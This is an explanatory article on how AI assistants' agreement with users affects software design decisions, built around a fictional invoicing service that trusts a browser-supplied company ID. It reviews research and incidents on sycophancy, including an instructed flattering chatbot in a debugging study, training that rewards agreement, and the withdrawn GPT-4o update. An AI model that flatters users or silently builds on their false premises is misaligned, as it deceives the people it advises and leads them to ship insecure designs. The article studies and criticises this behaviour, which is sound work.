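# Validation by AI assistants and the quality of technical design decisions

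## What it means for an assistant to validate a design

AI assistants are programs built on large language models that answer questions, write code and comment on work in ordinary language. Before building something, software developers and architects describe the plan to an assistant and ask whether it is good, and the assistant often agrees that it is. Validation is an assistant's affirmation of a user's idea, whether or not the idea is sound. A chatbot validates a plan in words, while a coding agent, which can edit files and run commands, can also validate it just by building it.

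This agreement worries researchers because of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It is unclear how much the agreement affects software quality. It may entrench bad designs, or people may learn from agreeable advice anyway. Insecure designs may also come mostly from questions nobody asked, in which case the tone of the answers hardly matters.

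### Design flaws and implementation bugs

A fictional service handles invoices for many companies. When a customer signs in, the web page shows that customer's company, and the browser sends the server a company ID with every request. The developer proposes that the server should trust this ID "because the front end already filters it". The page offers customers only their own company, but they control the browser. Anyone who has signed in can therefore edit the request, put in another company's ID, and receive that company's invoices.

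The technical name for this common weakness is an insecure direct object reference, according to *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), a joint advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and the US National Security Agency. An attacker can change the identifier in a web address, a form field or a cookie, or intercept the request and rewrite it. The advisory links this type of weakness to a 2019 breach at a US financial company that exposed more than 800 million personal financial files. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization*, a guide to securing programming interfaces, recommends the usual remedy, which is to ignore IDs that the client sends, use the one in the server's session record, and check permissions on each request.

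The developer's proposal is a design decision, meaning a choice about a system's structure, trust boundaries, components or technology that later work builds on. It also contains a design flaw, which is a weakness in the plan itself that remains even if all the code works as intended. An implementation bug is a mistake in code that departs from a sound plan. If the plan had required a permission check on every request and a programmer had forgotten it on one page, the omission would be a bug that a few lines of code could fix. Either kind of defect becomes a vulnerability if an attacker can exploit it. *Avoiding the Top 10 Security Flaws*, a report from the IEEE Center for Secure Design (Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues, 2014), distinguishes bugs from flaws in the same way. It lists several typical mistakes, including the invoicing developer's belief that the user interface can always restrict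 what a user sends to the server.

A design flaw becomes harder to fix as other work is built on it. Six months later, the invoicing service may have forty kinds of request that accept the browser's company ID, and a mobile app and a partner's accounting software that both send it. To fix the flaw, the team must choose a new way for the server to determine a customer's company, then change everything that relies on the old one. Some customers will be accountants who act for several companies, and the team must design permissions for them that the original plan lacked. *Insecure Design*, an entry in a well-known ranking of web security risks by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), states that a perfect implementation cannot fix an insecure design, because the missing control was never created.

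Flaws are also harder to detect automatically. The invoicing code does what its author intended, so the author's tests pass. CISA warns that some automated scanners cannot detect this class of weakness, and that no simple library or security function removes it, because each use is different.

The claim about cost rests more on reasoning and experience than on measurement. In Dark Reading's article *10 Common Software Security Design Flaws*, Neil Daswani, then a security engineer at Twitter, said that solving a problem at the design stage "automatically solves a bunch of problems later on". In the IEEE Computer Society's announcement of the same 2014 report, the security author Gary McGraw gave a practitioner's estimate that design flaws account for half of all software security issues. McGraw himself welcomed the new centre as a chance "to gather real data".

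### Which kinds of agreement count as sycophancy

Validation is often correct. If the developer had proposed taking the company ID from the server's session record, "yes, do that" would be good advice. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore reserve the word sycophancy for inappropriate agreement, meaning approval where the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Measuring it requires first establishing whether the user was right, not just counting how often the assistant agrees.

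An assistant can also agree by staying silent. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), a study of technical problem-solving, covers both directly endorsing a wrong belief and failing to suggest a better idea. An assistant might tell the invoicing developer that the plan is clean and efficient, or it might just write the code. The request rests on the false premise that filtering in the browser protects the data, and supplying working code without comment leaves it uncorrected.

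*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to sort these behaviours. It reviews 70 papers and classifies the behaviours by whether the assistant defers to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through tone, framing and omission. The table lists the categories and the number of papers covering each (one paper can cover several), with made-up examples for the invoicing service.

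| What the assistant defers to | Explicit form | Implicit form |
|---|---|---|
| A claim one can check | Agrees that the browser's filter protects the invoices (44 papers) | Writes the code without correcting the premise (11) |
| An opinion or preference | Agrees that simplicity matters more than an extra check (30) | Lists only the advantages of the simple version (16) |
| The user's abilities | Praises the developer's architectural instinct (12) | Reviews a junior developer's plan less strictly (1) |
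| The user's feelings | Endorses the developer's annoyance at the security team (11) | Leaves out a criticism that might sting (5) |

Research has concentrated on the top left of this table. Cases where an assistant builds on a mistaken premise without comment have received a quarter of the attention, though they may well be more common in design work, since developers ask for code at least as readily as for opinions.

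Mixing the categories has produced contradictory results. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested in the SycEval benchmark and the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT. SycEval tests whether a model gives way when a user disputes a fact, while ELEPHANT tests social validation and the acceptance of a user's framing. A good score on one kind of agreement is thus weak evidence about another, and neither benchmark is about software design.

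Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 researchers who had published on sycophancy or related subjects, and 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. They agreed far less on which behaviours count as sycophantic when they rated 24 of them from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). On a reliability measure where 1 would mean that any one researcher's ratings could stand in for another's, individual researchers scored .184. The group's average ratings were very stable, at .960, and ranked abandoning a correct answer when the user objects as the most sycophantic behaviour.

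Most of the disagreement concerns deference to the person. Explicit behaviours such as open flattery scored as sycophantic (a mean of 1.15), while deferential tone and softened criticism scored near neutral (0.14). Deference to the user's position scored almost the same whether it was explicit (1.13) or implicit (1.20). These scores only partly settle the question for technical advice, where the position is what matters, because the implicit items about positions mostly concerned opinions, and none of the 24 items described an assistant that silently builds on a false premise.

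### Why training rewards agreement

In the same survey, 88.7% of the experts agreed that learning from human preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher with the reward model. If the people choosing even slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, those answers get higher scores, and training makes the assistant more likely to agree.

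Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this account in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of human comparisons, had a language model label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and checked which features predicted the human choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. People also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability that an answer was chosen by more than about six percentage points.

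How a modest lean can grow in training is the subject of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Consider a question in which the user states something false. The model agrees with probability *p* before preference training and corrects the user otherwise. In an idealised version of the training, they prove that

change in the probability of agreeing = *p*(1 − *p*) × (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

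Each answer has a reward *r*, and β is how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. *m*₁ is the average of e^(β*r*) over agreeing answers, *m*₀ is the same average over correcting answers, and *Z* is the average over all answers. Agreement therefore increases exactly when *m*₁ exceeds *m*₀. When β is small, this means that agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at *p* = ½ and close to zero when the model is nearly certain to answer one way. Training can therefore shift a model most when it is undecided, which seems likely for many design questions because they involve unstated requirements and competing goals.

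Shapira and colleagues then checked how often real reward models meet the condition. For each question containing a user's error, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had the system draw several answers and keep the highest-scoring one. Drawing more answers increased agreement on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and increased correction on the rest. Preference training can evidently reduce sycophancy as well as increase it. The questions were quiz-style factual ones, so the percentages do not carry over to architecture.

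The newest evidence weakens the simplest explanation, that people just like flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one in three collections of human comparisons. The margins were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the preference appeared where the user was right, for example on valid factual claims. Where the user was wrong, the results varied between collections. For invalid moral and interpersonal claims, raters in one collection preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in another preferred the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. Still, the researchers note that a model can learn a general link between agreement and reward from examples in which agreement was deserved. They also found a source of agreement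 unrelated to raters. Across 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points.

The documented case of sycophancy in a finished product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable" and attributed this to too much attention to short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

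OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the sycophancy. Standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because the users had liked the model. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of the ratings, but it fits the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe.

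### Four steps from agreement to harm

An assistant's approval does not by itself put a vulnerability into a product. For that, four things have to happen in turn:

1. A developer states a flawed idea: the server will trust the browser's company ID.
2. The assistant endorses it, in words or by writing the code.
3. The developer keeps the idea, where doubt or a second opinion might have changed it.
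4. Review misses it, and the service goes live with every customer's invoices open to every other customer.

Two well-studied biases, confirmation bias and automation bias, could help an endorsed idea make it into the finished system. Confirmation bias is seeking and favouring evidence for what one already believes. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the medical version, in which a clinician overvalues findings that support a presumed diagnosis and ignores those that refute it. Automation bias is giving too much weight to an automated system's output and checking it too little. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, uses the standard definition from Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission when they fail to notice a problem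 because the system did not flag it.

A radiology experiment indicates how large the effect could be. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Acting on an assistant's wrong advice is called over-reliance, and expertise reduced it but did not eliminate it.

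The invoicing developer's situation could be worse than the radiologists'. The radiologists received a suggestion from outside, whereas the developer arrives with an idea already formed and the assistant approves it, so confirmation bias and automation bias reinforce each other. With pushback, an explicit, reasoned objection to what the user proposes, the two biases would counteract each other. Software work offers many opportunities for both. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Zhou, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes programming with AI as a shift from producing solutions to evaluating them, and both biases impair evaluation.

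Breaking the chain at any point prevents the harm. A reviewer who asks where the company ID comes from will stop the invoicing flaw, however warmly the assistant praised the design. The harm also depends on what developers would have done without the assistant. Some would have kept the idea without seeking any advice, so the endorsement changed nothing. Others would have asked a colleague, who might have objected or might have approved it. The damage that validation does is the difference between how often flawed ideas survive with the assistant and how often they survive without it. Measuring that difference requires a no-AI control, a comparison group that does the same task without an assistant. Comparing an agreeable assistant with a critical one is also useful, but for deciding which assistant to prefer.

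### What an approval is worth

How much the assistant's approval should raise the developer's confidence depends more on how often the assistant approves bad ideas than on how often it approves good ones. The figures below are hypothetical. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 proposals contain a flaw, and that the assistant either approves a proposal or objects to it.

| Illustrative assistant | Flawed proposals approved (of 300) | Sound proposals approved (of 700) | Flawed share of approvals | Flawed share of objections |
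|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable: approves 90% of flawed, 98% of sound | 270 | 686 | 28% | 68% |
| Discerning: approves 30% of flawed, 98% of sound | 90 | 686 | 12% | 94% |
| Contrary: approves 30% of flawed, 60% of sound | 90 | 420 | 18% | 43% |

The agreeable assistant approves 956 proposals, of which 270, or about 28%, are flawed. The chance of a flaw was 30% before the developer asked, so the approval lowers it by about two percentage points. Approval from the discerning assistant lowers it to 90 / 776, or about 12%. The two assistants treat sound proposals identically, so a developer whose ideas are usually good could work with either for weeks and notice little difference.

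An approval multiplies the odds that a proposal is sound by the approval rate for sound proposals divided by the rate for flawed ones. For the agreeable assistant, this ratio is 0.98 / 0.90, or about 1.09, so its approval provides almost no information. For the discerning one, it is about 3.3. The ratio does not depend on how many proposals are flawed to begin with, but the chance that an approved proposal is flawed does. If 60% of a less experienced team's proposals were flawed, a proposal approved by the agreeable assistant would still have a 58% chance of being flawed, and one approved by the discerning assistant would have a 31% chance.

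An agreeable assistant's rare objections are more informative than its approvals. When it objects, the chance that the proposal is flawed rises from 30% to 68%. Approving fewer proposals does not solve the problem by itself, as the contrary assistant shows. It lets through no more flawed proposals than the discerning one, but it rejects 280 sound ones, and more than half of its objections are mistaken. A developer who saw that many false alarms would have some reason to stop reading its objections.

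## The case that agreement makes technical decisions worse

The case against validation is that an agreeable assistant's approval makes developers much more confident in their plans, even though it approves nearly everything. A developer who half suspects that the browser should not decide whose invoices the server sends has a reason to read the documentation, ask a colleague or run a quick test. When the assistant approves the plan, the doubt fades and the developer no longer sees a reason to check. The developer also feels well advised, and brings the next idea to the same assistant.

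### How agreement could stop a check

Research on advice supports the first step, from agreement to confidence. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, summarises several earlier experiments. In one, people bet on their own judgement and could change the bet after seeing a partner's judgement. Agreement raised their confidence more than disagreement lowered it, and the strength of the partner's opinion affected them only when the partner agreed. In another, people became more certain when an AI system's advice matched their initial judgement. People also trust a consensus even when the opinions in it are redundant. A developer who asks three assistants may get that kind of consensus, because the assistants probably learned from much of the same material.

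Medical researchers call it a false confirmation error when a physician and an AI system agree and both are wrong. *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* discusses this type of error, among others.

An assistant's silence about a mistake can have the same effect as praise. One student in the debugging experiment by Bo and colleagues told interviewers that "if I'm wrong, the [chatbot] should correct me". Anyone who believes this will assume that uncorrected work is right and see little point in checking it again.

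The clearest evidence that AI advice removes doubt comes from experiments on film trivia. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask the model. In a later one, access to the model raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 and lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%. People consulted the model less when they were paid for correct answers and fined for wrong ones, but even with a reminder of the stakes before every question, they declined only 8% of the time, against 41% without AI.

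These experiments tested advice, not agreement. Many participants presumably had no answer of their own until they were given one, whereas the invoicing developer already has an answer and the assistant approves it. Approval probably removes doubt at least as easily as advice does, but the film questions can't show whether it does.

Less doubt also does not always mean less checking. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three of them, and recorded which websites they opened. Whether people checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as their trust in chatbots. Some always checked and some never did, so agreement could hardly have changed either group's behavior. It could matter more for people who check only when something seems off. People did, however, accept more wrong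 answers from a warm chatbot than from a neutral one. None of these experiments counted the checks that developers skip after an assistant approves a design, which is the evidence most needed to support the argument.

### Why confirming examples cannot expose a wrong rule

Agreement can also undermine the checks that people do make. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied this with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. Many guessed something like "increasing even numbers" and tested the guess with triples such as 8-10-12. The rule was only that the numbers increase, so every triple they tried fit and seemed to support the wrong guess. Trying 3-4-9 would have exposed the mistake, because it breaks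 the guess but obeys the rule.

Batista and Griffiths changed the rule to "all three numbers are even" and had a chatbot supply the examples. Each of 557 people saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be correct. The chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, then showed another triple, and the person guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The examples obeyed the true rule. People were divided into five groups, and the chatbot had different instructions for each group.

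| Instructions to the chatbot | Example shown to someone who guessed "increases by 2" | Share who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Use a preset list of random even numbers | Unrelated to the guess | 29.5% |
| Contradict the guess | 2-8-14 | 14.1% |
| Praise the person's thinking | Model's choice | 11.8% |
| Confirm the guess | 8-10-12 | 8.4% |
| Run the game, with no advice on choosing examples (default) | Model's choice | 5.9% |

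People who saw random examples were five times as likely to find the rule as people who used the default chatbot, and their confidence fell by an average of 56.8 points between the first round and the last. Confidence fell by 20.6 points among people who saw contradicting examples, but rose by 9.5 points among those who saw confirming examples and by 5.4 points among those who used the default chatbot.

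The fivefold difference comes from an exploratory comparison. The comparisons that Batista and Griffiths preregistered gave weaker results for discovery. The default chatbot did worse than the contradicting one by 8.2 percentage points (p = .043, one-sided), and the difference between confirming and contradicting examples was not statistically significant. People in the random group were also the most likely to leave before giving a final rating, so those who stayed may have been the more determined ones. The evidence for the differences in confidence is much stronger.

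Praise seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples, since the chatbot told to flatter did no worse than the default one. More surprisingly, random examples did better than contradicting ones, possibly because an example chosen to contradict one guess can still fit similar guesses. The triple 2-8-14 rules out "increases by 2" but not "increases in equal steps", so a person can adjust the guess and carry on. A triple like 14-2-38 rules out both. If this explanation is right, an assistant that objects to one detail of a plan may help less than one that brings up cases the developer had not considered.

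People do not have to be biased for this to happen. Batista and Griffiths consider a person who updates beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule. After seeing some initial data *d*₀, the person gives each hypothesis *h* a probability *p*(*h* | *d*₀), picks one of them, *h*\*, and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot ignores *h*\* and draws its examples from the real process. After *n* examples, the person's belief in each hypothesis is proportional to

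*p*(*h* | *d*₀) × *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) × … × *p*(*d*ₙ | *h*)

With enough examples, the true rule wins, provided it is among the hypotheses. A sycophantic chatbot draws its example from *p*(*d* | *h*\*) instead, meaning from the cases one would expect if the person were right. The person does not know this and updates as before. Averaged over the hypotheses that people might name and the examples they might then see, the new belief in *h* is

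Σ over *d*₁ of [ *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) *p*(*h* | *d*₀) / *A* ] × *B* = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

*A* is how probable the person thinks the example *d*₁ is, taking all hypotheses together. *B* is how often the chatbot produces it. Because the chatbot generates examples from the person's own hypotheses, *A* and *B* are equal and cancel, leaving the belief the person started with. If people on average gave the right rule a 20% chance before the conversation, they still give it 20% on average afterwards, but each person tends to become surer of the hypothesis they named.

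A numerical example shows where the false confidence comes from. Suppose the puzzle uses whole numbers from 1 to 100. There are 125,000 triples of even numbers, and in only 48 of them does each number exceed the last by two. Someone who assumes 8-10-12 was drawn at random from the triples that fit the true rule will conclude that it is about 2,600 times as probable under "even numbers increasing by two" as under "even numbers", and should multiply the odds on the narrow rule by that factor. But if the chatbot chose the triple because it fits the narrow rule, the person would have seen such a triple whichever rule was true, so the odds should not change.

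Knowing that a chatbot tends to agree may not protect users from being misled. The trade publication PPC Land reported on a simulation by Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) in which agreeable chatbots led ideally rational users to become confident in false beliefs. Neither factual guardrails on the chatbot nor warnings to the users fully solved the problem. Leaving the search to the model is also risky. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), language models played similar rule-discovery games themselves, and across 1,200 games a model's confirmation bias strongly predicted failure.

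The invoicing flaw has the same structure as Wason's puzzle. The server answers any request from someone who has signed in, but the developer believes it answers only if the company ID belongs to the customer's own company. The tests that come to mind first are requests that fit the developer's belief, and every such request also fits what the server really does, just as every set of increasing even numbers is also a set of increasing numbers.

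| Test | Result if the design is sound | Result if the server trusts the browser |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's user asks for A's invoices | A's invoices | A's invoices |
| Company B's user asks for B's invoices | B's invoices | B's invoices |
| Company A's user asks for B's invoices | Refusal | B's invoices |

A developer could write hundreds of tests like the first two and learn nothing about the flaw. If the developer asks an assistant for tests showing that customers can see their own invoices, an assistant that takes the request literally will write those tests. They will all pass, and they will look like strong evidence.

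Batista and Griffiths cite earlier work showing that testing the cases where one expects success is close to the best strategy when the thing one is looking for is rare. A developer who wants to know why one request in ten thousand fails, for example, does well to test the suspected cause directly. The strategy fails when the developer's belief covers only part of what is happening. This is often the case in security, where the system does everything the designer wanted but also does something else.

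Developers have an advantage over the people in the experiment, who had to rely on the triples the chatbot showed them. A developer can send the server any request, and one with another company's ID would reveal the flaw within a minute. Agreement does harm here only if it keeps the developer from thinking of that request or bothering to send it.

### Debugging with an agreeable chatbot

Bo and colleagues tested the effect of chatbot agreement on technical work. They asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two short programs. One trained a model to predict which citizens had high incomes, and the other trained a model to predict which wines were of high quality. The researchers had planted four conceptual errors in each program. Students wrote down some guesses about what was wrong, then repaired one program with a highly sycophantic chatbot and the other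 with a less sycophantic one. They had 10 to 15 minutes for each.

Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and began with the same hidden step. One language model read the student's message together with notes on the planted errors, and listed what the student seemed to believe and what the student seemed not to realise. A second model then wrote the reply using this list, without seeing the notes. The less sycophantic chatbot needed no further instructions, because the list was enough to make it correct misconceptions. The researchers told the sycophantic one to affirm the student's beliefs even if they were flawed, suggest solutions that matched them, and never correct the student or hint at a better answer.

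One student, for example, thought that the income model could not be overfitting because it used only six features. A model overfits when it learns its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. This model was overfitting, since nothing in the code limited its complexity. From such a message, the hidden step would produce a note that the student does not realise a complex model can overfit even with few features. The less sycophantic chatbot would use the note to explain the mistake and suggest limiting the depth of the model's decision trees. The sycophantic one would use it to agree with the student and help with some other change, leaving the planted error in place.

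The student who held this belief was using the less sycophantic chatbot, which corrected it. The student dismissed the correction, did not apply the suggested fix, and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because it had said overfitting was the problem. Pushback gives people a chance to change their minds, but they may keep a misconception they hold firmly.

Bo and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, which is useful when one category is rare. Low earners outnumbered high earners ten to one in the income data, so a model that called everyone a low earner would be right about 91% of the time but find no high earners. F1 reveals this failure because it combines precision, the share of people labelled as high earners who are high earners, with recall, the share of all high earners that the model finds.

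F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In a sample of the performance figures that students saw, precision for high earners was 0.22 and recall was 0.09 on the test data, for an F1 of 0.13. The same model scored 0.78 on the training data, and a gap that large is a typical sign of overfitting. To compare students, the researchers put each result on a scale from 0% (the original program) to 100% (a version with all the proposed fixes).

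Students achieved 49.3% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one (p = .003). The 4.8% is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of 41 and 63 points, and some students must have made the model worse. The experiment is good evidence that there was a difference, but the size of that difference is very uncertain, since the reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17 to 72 points.

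The students asked misconceived questions at similar rates with both chatbots and relied on the advice to a similar degree. But they spent a significantly larger share of their time with the sycophantic chatbot in over-reliance (p = .0004), which here meant making conceptually wrong changes on its recommendation. One student, who said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," asked a misconceived question about the wine program, received code unrelated to the real problem, and spent several turns trying to get it to run.

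A quiz before and after each session asked the students how confident they were in 12 statements about the program. With the less sycophantic chatbot, they moved towards the truth on points where they had been wrong. With the sycophantic one, their wrong beliefs did not change significantly. The students mostly missed a correction they could have had. Their results don't show that agreement entrenches mistakes, unlike those of the number puzzle, where people grew more confident in wrong answers. Students who frequently used language models were less affected.

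Without a no-AI control, nobody knows how the students would have done alone. If they would have achieved about 5% of the improvement, the sycophantic chatbot did no harm and the less sycophantic one helped a lot. If they would have achieved 25%, the sycophantic chatbot left them worse off than having no assistant.

The sycophantic chatbot was instructed to supply solutions that matched the student's mistake, so it also gave worse technical advice. Before the experiment, the researchers compared the two chatbots on 80 questions based on misconceptions. A language model judged the less sycophantic one more accurate in 68% of comparisons and the sycophantic one in 23%. On open questions, the two did not differ significantly. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of agreement from the effect of wrong code, or show that an approving tone alone does any harm. Agreement and wrong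 code often occur together in practice, because an assistant that accepts a false premise will usually build on it.

The less sycophantic chatbot also had an unusual advantage, because its list of misconceptions came from a model that had seen the solutions. An ordinary assistant has no such list and would miss some of the errors. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their setup may exaggerate the effect. They also encouraged students to put their own guesses to the chatbot. In pilot studies, when students just asked what was wrong with the code, the two chatbots behaved much alike. A developer who asks "what are the weaknesses of this design?" may get less sycophancy than one who asks "this is fine, isn't it?"

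Neither the debugging tasks nor the number puzzle involved security architecture. The students could rerun their programs and see a new score, so they had a chance to notice when a change had not helped. A developer who trusts the company ID sent by the browser gets no such signal, because the right invoices still appear on the screen. Agreement could do more damage when mistakes are this hard to notice. However, architects usually know their subject better than these students did, and often have colleagues who will read the plan.

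### Why people keep choosing agreeable assistants

Of the 24 students, 17 (71%) did not notice the sycophancy. Twelve of these saw no difference between the chatbots, and five noticed something else, such as the formatting or the depth of the explanations. Average ratings for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly between the chatbots. One student blamed their worse result with the sycophantic chatbot on having asked it irrelevant or uninformed questions. Users who blame themselves have no reason to change assistants. However, the students spent only about 15 minutes with each chatbot, so a smaller share of people might miss the sycophancy in daily use.

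People may prefer an assistant that agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments in which 2,405 people in the United States received replies about personal conflicts that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. People rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the two experiments that compared reply styles or used a live chat, they also trusted the endorsing AI's capability 6 to 8% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

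Participants often described the endorsing models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the models had only repeated the participants' own views. A developer who makes the same mistake will treat an assistant's approval as an independent second opinion. Companies also have little commercial reason to remove a behaviour that brings users back, and OpenAI found with GPT-4o that user ratings can make a model more agreeable.

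The preference for agreement may be weaker in technical work. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Their results may therefore partly reflect dislike of criticism, and being told that you treated a friend badly probably hurts more than being told that your model is overfitting. In the debugging experiment, the student who dismissed the correction about overfitting rated the less sycophantic chatbot lower for it, but the group as a whole did not. On average, students gave that chatbot higher ratings for suggesting alternative ideas, for keeping them engaged and for how much their model had improved. One said that agreement made them take the chatbot's answers "with a grain of salt" and that they would rather it were rude. Two others found a positive tone encouraging and said it made them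 more willing to ask questions. With only 24 students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest overall preference for agreement.

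## The case that people learn from agreeable advice anyway

An assistant can agree with a developer and still pass on useful information. It might call an invoicing plan clean and practical, list its advantages, and add that customers can edit whatever their browsers send. A developer who knows that assistants tend to agree can ignore the praise and act on the warning. On this view, sycophantic advice is worse than it could be but still better than no advice.

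The economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this view with the no-AI control that the debugging experiment lacked. They asked whether talking to a chatbot pushes people further towards the choice they already favour, and found that, on average, it made people lean towards that choice less.

### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,510 people in the United States each complete ten tasks drawn at random from a set of 30. They took the tasks from earlier work by other economists, so they could not pick ones that suited a particular result. Seven of the 30 have a correct answer. In one of these, a red bag holds 60% red marbles and a blue bag holds 40%, and the blue bag is twice as likely to be the one in use. Someone draws a red marble, and participants estimate the chance that it came from the red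 bag. The correct answer is 43%. Most of the other tasks depend on preferences, such as how to split $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, or how many dull counting jobs to take on at 25 cents each.

After reading a task, participants said which way they were leaning, for example towards more counting jobs or fewer. Before making their final choice, they talked to a baseline chatbot, talked to a more sycophantic one, or had no conversation. The condition was random, and everyone went through each one three or four times. The conversations lasted up to four minutes and opened with a message stating the participant's leaning. Half of the chatbots ran on GPT-4o and half on the newer GPT-5.2. The more sycophantic version had one extra instruction, to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide".

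To measure sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations for and against the choices. A language model then marked which of them the chatbot had raised in each of about 10,000 conversations. About 62% of the baseline chatbot's arguments supported the participant's leaning. With the extra instruction, the share rose to 77%.

One participant was leaning towards taking on many counting jobs. The baseline chatbot replied that this could increase earnings, but warned that repetitive work often feels longer than expected. It later calculated that 20 jobs would pay $5 for roughly 20 to 40 minutes of counting. When the participant mentioned that the commitment was binding, it advised choosing a number they were sure to finish, and they chose ten. Another participant, who was leaning towards few jobs, chose four after talking to the more sycophantic chatbot, which called their inclination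 sensible, offered no argument for doing more, and told them to trust their instinct.

### What the conversations changed

Conlon and Schwardmann compared the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions, measuring the gap in standard deviations of each task's choices. Without a chatbot, the two groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart. A baseline conversation with a sycophantic chatbot reduced the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. Both groups moved by similar amounts. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the only task with even marginal evidence of a wider gap was about how much people would pay for coffee.

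| Change compared with no conversation, in standard deviations | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between opposite-leaning people's choices | −0.22 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Gap in how sure they were that the right answer lay on their side | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Size of errors on tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty about the final choice, tasks with a correct answer | +0.16 | +0.17 |
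| Certainty about the final choice, other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |

The extra sycophancy removed about 85% of the convergence, but it did not push people further apart than they would have been without a chatbot. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, errors were still 0.12 standard deviations smaller with the baseline chatbot, but only 0.04 smaller with the more sycophantic one, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

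The results on confidence are less reassuring. The more sycophantic chatbot had little effect on what people chose, but it made them more confident in their choices and more certain that their original leaning was right. The case against validation starts from this kind of unearned confidence, though the experiment did not measure whether it would stop people from checking further.

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap. Only 10% predicted that it would narrow the gap by at least as much as it did. Conlon and Schwardmann had first asked how sycophantic the chatbot would be, and they acknowledge that this may have made the experts' predictions more pessimistic.

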